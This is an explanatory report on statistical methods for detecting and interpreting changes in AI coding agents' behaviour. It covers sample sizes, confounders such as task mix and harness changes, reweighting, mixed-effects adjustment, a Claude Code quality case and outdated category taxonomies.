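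Bhardwaj's AgentAssay reports a regression only if the p-value is below the threshold and the observed drop is at least $\delta$, a minimum size the developer chooses. It reports a pass only if the test had enough power to detect a drop of that size, and otherwise calls the result inconclusive. The inconclusive category is useful because the lack of a significant difference in a small sample is weak evidence that nothing changed.

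However, the minimum-size condition makes the rule miss about half of the regressions whose true drop is exactly $\delta$, no matter how many runs there are. This is because the observed drop will be smaller than $\delta$ about half the time. The paper's theorem gives a higher detection rate, but its proof covers only the significance test. A developer who wants to catch drops of 10 percentage points reliably should therefore set $\delta$ well below 10.

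### How many runs does a rare behaviour need?

To detect a change in a behaviour's rate from $p_A$ to $p_B$, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\bigl[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\bigr]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

independent runs. This is the formula Bhardwaj uses for pass rates. Here $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate, $1-\beta$ is the power, and each $z$ is the corresponding point of the normal distribution. For a one-sided test at 5% with 80% power, the squared sum is 6.18.

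| Old rate | New rate | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | about 300 |
| 10% | 20% | about 155 |
| 1% | 2% | about 1,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 18,500 |

Detecting a doubling in a behaviour's rate takes roughly ten times as many runs when the behaviour is ten times rarer. If the old version never shows the behaviour, the new version needs at least five cases for significance in a one-sided Fisher's exact test with equal samples. If the new version's true rate is 1%, an 80% chance of seeing five or more cases requires about 670 runs per version. If a behaviour doesn't occur in $n$ independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, or 3% after 100 runs.

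These figures assume perfect labels, and labelling errors increase them. Repeated runs of a few tasks also provide less evidence about tasks in general than the same number of runs on different tasks. But repetition can be better for comparing models in particular situations. With 300 tool choices per model, AgentProv distinguished 95.2% of model pairs using 30 templates with 10 choices each, but only 68.6% using 60 templates with 5 each. Five choices are too few to estimate how often a model chooses each of several tools.

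Developers can sometimes save runs by using a sequential test, which sets stricter stopping criteria in advance. Checking the p-value after every batch and stopping when it falls below 0.05 is not valid, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Bhardwaj's sequential test of the pass rate needed 22 runs instead of a fixed 100. It stopped at 22 every time because the agents never failed a task, so the saving could be smaller for agents that sometimes fail.

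## Does a measured shift mean that the agent itself changed?

A statistical test can show that two populations of runs differ, but not why. A change in the tasks or the environment can shift a histogram even if the agent chooses its actions as before. So can a change in how an operator records or labels the runs, even if the runs themselves are the same.

| Other cause | Example | What to check |
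|---|---|---|
| New mix of tasks | users bring more debugging work | compare runs of the same kind of task |
| Revised harness | the prompt now tells the agent to test before submitting | run the old and new harness on the same tasks |
| Renamed or added tools | a `run_tests` tool replaces `pytest` in the shell | map both names to one event |
| Different logging | the log starts to include subagents' calls | compare only what both logs contain |
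| Changed environment | a search service times out, so the agent repeats its calls | compare the results that the tools returned |
| New labelling or embedding model | the new labeller marks more steps as planning | label the old runs again |

A revised harness changes the agent that users interact with, but a developer who wants to know whether a new model caused the shift has to separate the model's effect from the harness's.

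### Reweighting to a common mix of tasks

Suppose an operator collects 1,000 runs in each of two months and computes the share of calls in each run that are test calls. The averages are as follows.

| Kind of task | January runs | Test share | February runs | Test share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New features | 800 | 10% | 500 | 10% |
| Debugging | 200 | 30% | 500 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 14% | 1,000 | 20% |

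The overall share rises by six percentage points only because users brought more debugging tasks. The agent tests exactly as much as before on each kind of task. The rise would still easily be statistically significant with this many runs.

To remove the effect, the operator chooses one mix of tasks and applies it to both months. If $w_g$ is the share of task type $g$ in the chosen mix and $\bar y_g$ is a month's average for that type, the reweighted average is

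$$\bar y_w = \sum_g w_g\,\bar y_g .$$

With January's mix, February's average is $0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 14\%$, the same as January's. The operator can get the same result by weighting each February new-feature run by 1.6 and each February debugging run by 0.4.

A change in the mix can also reverse the apparent direction of a real change. If the February shares had been 8% and 28%, the agent would have tested less on both kinds of task, but the overall average would have risen from 14% to 18%. Reweighting gives 12%, a fall of two points.

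Reweighting makes the average less precise, because a few runs with large weights can dominate it. With the weights above, the 1,000 February runs are about as informative as 735 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also can't correct for a kind of task that is missing from one month.

Reweighting also depends on tasks of the same type being similar from month to month. If February's debugging tasks were harder than January's, the two months would still not be comparable. The operator should sort tasks by the user's request, not by what the agent did. Suppose the agent starts running more tests, and a labelling model classifies runs with many tests as "debugging". The new testing habit would then look like a change in the task mix, and reweighting would remove the change the operator was looking for.

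### Several changes at once in Claude Code

In early 2026, some users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code complained that its work had got worse. One of them published *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), an analysis of 234,760 tool calls written by Claude. The agent read 6.6 files for every edit between 30 January and 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. The analysis attributes this to a reduction in the model's thinking, the reasoning it writes before it acts.

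The fall is large, but several other things changed at about the same time.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | launch of Opus 4.6, which decides for itself how long to think | model and settings |
| Early March | the user expands from two subsystems to ten projects | task mix |
| 3 or 4 March | default reasoning effort falls from high to medium | harness |
| 5–12 March | the text of the model's thinking disappears from the user's logs | logging |
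| 26 March | a bug starts deleting earlier thinking in some resumed sessions | harness |

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the logging change hid the thinking without reducing it, and had probably influenced the analysis. That weakens any conclusion based on the missing text. The logging change doesn't explain the fall in reads per edit, because the logs still contained the tool calls. Cherny also wrote that the February launch and the lower default effort would have affected how much the model thought.

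Reads per edit began to fall in mid-February, before the changes to effort and logging. The new model and its settings could explain that, but the user's tasks may have changed too. The baseline is also weak because Claude had deleted most of the user's January logs. The published percentages imply only about 1,200 edits in the early period, compared with about 15,000 in the later one. The logs are good evidence that behaviour changed in this user's work, but we can't tell from them how much each possible cause contributed.

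Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced users' complaints to three changes: the lower default effort, the bug of 26 March, and an instruction added to the system prompt on 16 April. The changes affected different groups of users on different dates, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic reports that its API, through which developers use the models directly, was unaffected.

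The April instruction told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. An instruction like this could reduce the number of steps that a labeller marks as planning, and shift the embeddings of the steps, even if the agent chose the same tools as before.

### Adjusting for task and harness together

When many models have run on many tasks in several harnesses, a regression can estimate the effects of all three at once. In the study of behavioural traits, Zhao and colleagues did this for every feature before they compared models. For the feature value $y_i$ of run $i$, they fit

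$$y_i = \mu + \alpha_{t(i)} + \beta_{h(i)} + \gamma_{m(i)} + e_i .$$

Here $\mu$ is a general level, $\alpha_{t(i)}$ the effect of the kind of task, $\beta_{h(i)}$ the effect of the harness, $\gamma_{m(i)}$ the effect of the model, and $e_i$ the remaining variation. The task and harness effects are *fixed*, meaning the regression estimates a separate offset for each kind of task and each harness. The model effects are *random*, meaning the regression treats them as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and estimates that distribution's variance. A regression with both kinds of effect is called a mixed-effects model.

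Zhao and colleagues then subtract the estimated task and harness offsets from every run and add back the average offset to preserve the feature's overall level. The adjusted value still includes the model's effect and the variation between its runs.

They never subtract the model effect $\gamma$, but leaving it out of the regression would distort the harness offsets. Suppose model A always uses 20% of its calls for tests and model B uses 10%, whatever the harness. Harness 1 has 90 runs of A and 10 of B, and harness 2 has 10 runs of A and 90 of B. The harness averages are then 19% and 11%. Without $\gamma$, the regression would attribute this eight-point difference to the harness, and subtracting it would shrink the gap between the models from 10 points to 3.6. With $\gamma$ included, the gap stays almost intact because each model behaves the same in both harnesses.

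Adjusting for the harness depends on having models that run in more than one harness. If model A ran only in harness 1 and model B only in harness 2, the data would fit a pure model effect, a pure harness effect, or any combination of the two. The regression would assign the whole gap to the harness, and after the adjustment A and B would look the same. Zhao and colleagues avoid the simplest form of this problem by first discarding every harness that ran only one model.

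The problem can remain even when each harness has several models. Suppose A and B run only in harness 1, with test shares of 30% and 20%, while C and D run only in harness 2, with 15% and 5%. The regression attributes the 15-point gap between the two group averages to the harness, so its estimates for A and C are equal, each five points above the group's average. Those estimates are correct only if the two groups of models would test equally often in the same harness, and nothing in the data shows whether they would.

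When companies' products are compared, the models, harnesses and users often all differ at once. For example, SyFI TraceLab looked for context compaction, in which a harness replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary. It found compaction in 4.4% of Claude sessions and 17.4% of Codex sessions. This difference could come from the models, the harnesses' rules for when to compact, or longer sessions among Codex users.

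The regression also assumes a harness changes every model by the same amount. An instruction to run more tests may affect one model strongly and another hardly at all, and a single offset per harness can't represent both. If a harness changes but keeps its name, all its versions receive the same offset, which adds further error. Zhao and colleagues solve the opposite problem, where one harness is recorded under several names, by mapping the names in their sources to a single list.

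Model and harness effects are particularly hard to separate when comparing versions of a single product, since both may change on the same day. In its Claude Code release notes for 9 November, Anthropic (2026) lists a new default Fable model and a new option for applying a settings file to remotely controlled sessions. The settings option may have had little effect on behaviour, but comparing runs from before and after that date can't confirm this.

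A developer who can still run the old versions can do better by running both models in both harnesses on the same tasks. Suppose the old model uses 14% of its calls for tests in the old harness and 20% in the new one, while the new model uses 15% and 21%. The harness then accounts for six points of the total rise and the model for one. If the new harness had raised the new model's share by only two points, that would show that the harness's effect depends on the model. The same approach works for parts of a harness. Anthropic removed lines from its system prompt and repeated a broad set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company then withdrew the instruction about length.

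### The same shift can be good or bad news

Even when a developer has established that an agent changed, it may have become neither better nor worse. Ma and colleagues tested whether common behavioural signals relate to success in the same way across different agents. They used their 64,380 categorised runs from 126 configurations, each of which paired a model with one of 43 harnesses.

They analysed each configuration separately, so that differences between agents would not be mixed with differences between an agent's own successes and failures. For each behavioural feature, they compared the runs that solved their task with the runs that did not, using the rank-biserial correlation $r$. If we pick one solved and one unsolved run at random,

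$$r = P(\text{solved run has the lower value}) - P(\text{solved run has the higher value}).$$

A positive $r$ for the error rate means that solved runs tend to have fewer errors. 119 configurations had enough solved and unsolved runs for this comparison. The table shows how many configurations went in each direction, and the rest had no measurable direction.

| Feature | Lower in solved runs | Higher in solved runs |
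|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 47 | 48 |
| Share of tests | 29 | 55 |
| Share of exploration | 61 | 44 |
| Share of modifications | 60 | 42 |
| Number of turns | 111 | 4 |
| Repeated action patterns | 113 | 3 |
| Switching back and forth | 102 | 8 |
| Variety of three-turn patterns | 106 | 9 |

A lower error rate was associated with success in 47 configurations and with failure in 48. So a developer can't tell from a higher error rate alone whether an update made the agent worse.

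A feature with no relation to success would also produce about as many positive values as negative ones by chance, so an even split does not by itself prove opposite meanings. Ma and colleagues therefore report $I^2$, the share of the variation between configurations beyond what sampling noise would produce. For the error rate it was 69%, so many of the differences are probably real. Some of the 95 configurations may still have effects too small to distinguish from zero.

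Ma and colleagues suggest that the agents' ways of working explain the disagreement. Few errors may mean that an agent that explores at length before editing found the right code, while many errors may mean that an agent that edits and tests in quick succession is persistently revising its work. Reproducing a bug also raises the error rate, because failed tests count as errors in their data. Task difficulty is another possible explanation, because each configuration solved a partly different set of tasks. The study's data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

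The order change in the running example is that the agent stops testing after its edit. Running at least one test after a modification was associated with success in 50 configurations and with failure in 33, so the absence of such a test does not reliably predict failure. Ma and colleagues warn that the tests were fully visible in these runs, which may have made agents test less than they would in ordinary use.

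Some signals kept their direction in most configurations. Solved runs were usually shorter, repeated fewer patterns of action, and switched back and forth less. The average $r$ for the number of turns was 0.32, so a random solved run would be shorter than a random unsolved one about 66% of the time. Ma and colleagues treat these signals as one broad property, the complexity of a run, because they are closely correlated. The configurations agree on the direction of these differences but not their size, so a limit on turns that suits one agent may be wrong for another.

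A stable direction also doesn't show that making runs shorter would solve more tasks. Agents solve easy tasks more often and in fewer turns, which could produce the same pattern. If a new version has shorter runs on the same tasks, it may be working more efficiently or giving up sooner. The developer has to compare the two versions' solve rates to find out.

### Does the harness or the model explain the disagreement?

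Ma and colleagues next asked why the relation between behaviour and success varied so much between configurations. The harness explained 64% of the real variation in how strongly the number of turns was related to success, and the model's family explained 10%.

The comparison favours the harness, because a regression with 43 harness labels can fit more chance variation than one with six model families. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the harness labels at random, the labels still explained 33% of the variation on average, and more than 45% in one shuffle out of twenty. The result for the number of turns is well above that range, but the harness explained only 35.5% of the variation in the error rate, which is no better than random labels. The study therefore shows that the meaning of the error rate varies between agents, but not that the harness causes the variation.

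Seven of the 13 features passed this check, and six of those measure a run's length or how its actions follow one another. For the share of tests and for testing after a modification, the model family explained more than chance would, but the harness did not. The effects of model family and harness are hard to separate in these data, as in the mixed-effects regression, because 36 of the harnesses had run models from only one family.

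Three models that each ran in six to eight harnesses provide stronger evidence that the harness changes behaviour itself. With the model held fixed, the harness made a significant difference in all 27 tests of how the agents acted and explained 17% to 90% of the variation. Most of the differences remained when the researchers compared runs on the same task. These comparisons don't show which part of the harness mattered.

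Ma and colleagues grouped the configurations into types with similar runs and compared the effects of the model and the harness within each type. The harness had the larger effect in 44 of 63 comparisons, but among agents with long, exploratory runs, the model had the larger effect in 12 of 18.

### Old categories and new behaviour

Comparisons over many months are also harder because the categories become outdated. Suppose an operator builds a list of three categories from January's runs. By June, the agent has begun to delegate work to subagents, which it never did in January. If the operator assigns every step to the most similar category, the delegations may be labeled "search".

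| Category | January | June, old list | June, old list with "other" | June, new list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 30% | 38% | 26% | 26% |
| Edit | 40% | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| Test | 30% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Other | – | – | 12% | 0% |
| Delegate | – | – | – | 12% |

With the old list, searching appears to have increased from 30% to 38%, but it actually fell to 26%. A new list makes the drop visible, but if the operator applies it only to June, the two months are sorted into different categories. The comparison would be especially unreliable if the new list also distinguished searching from editing differently.

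*Taxi*, a technical report from the company Rival, describes a system that addresses this by versioning its taxonomies and its data separately. Each taxonomy is a tree of step categories that nobody can alter after publication. An analyst who wants different categories publishes a new version, and the old one remains available. Analysts can therefore sort old runs with a new taxonomy or new runs with an old one. In the example, the operator would apply the new list to the January runs as well and find that delegation rose from 0% to 12%.

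Versioning keeps the record accurate, but someone still has to notice when the categories are out of date. *Taxi* acknowledges that an old taxonomy can misrepresent new data. Its embedding clusters make outdated categories harder to notice because they assign every step to the nearest cluster, however far away it is. Its text patterns can leave a step unassigned, and so can its decision models, which choose among written definitions but can select none of them. Rival calls the use of decision models experimental, and the report doesn't test whether any of these methods measures changes over time correctly.

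If the share of steps labelled "other" rises from 2% to 14%, the agent is probably doing something that the list of categories doesn't cover, or the logs have changed format. A steady share doesn't rule out a change in the agent, because one unusual behaviour may have replaced another, and a new behaviour may resemble an old category closely enough to be placed there. The operator should also read a sample of steps from "other" and from the large categories.

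Applying a new list of categories to old runs takes little compute with text patterns or stored embeddings, but a language model has to read every step again. If that takes too much compute, the operator can label a random sample from each month. Old logs that record less than the new ones may lack the evidence needed to assign a new category.

The same procedure distinguishes the effect of a new labelling model from a change in the agent's behaviour. Suppose the old labeller marked 12% of January's steps as planning, and the new labeller marks 19% of June's. If the new labeller also marks 18% of January's steps, six of the seven percentage points come from the change of labeller. Only the remaining point could reflect a change in the runs, and it may still come from the tasks, the harness or chance rather than the agent.
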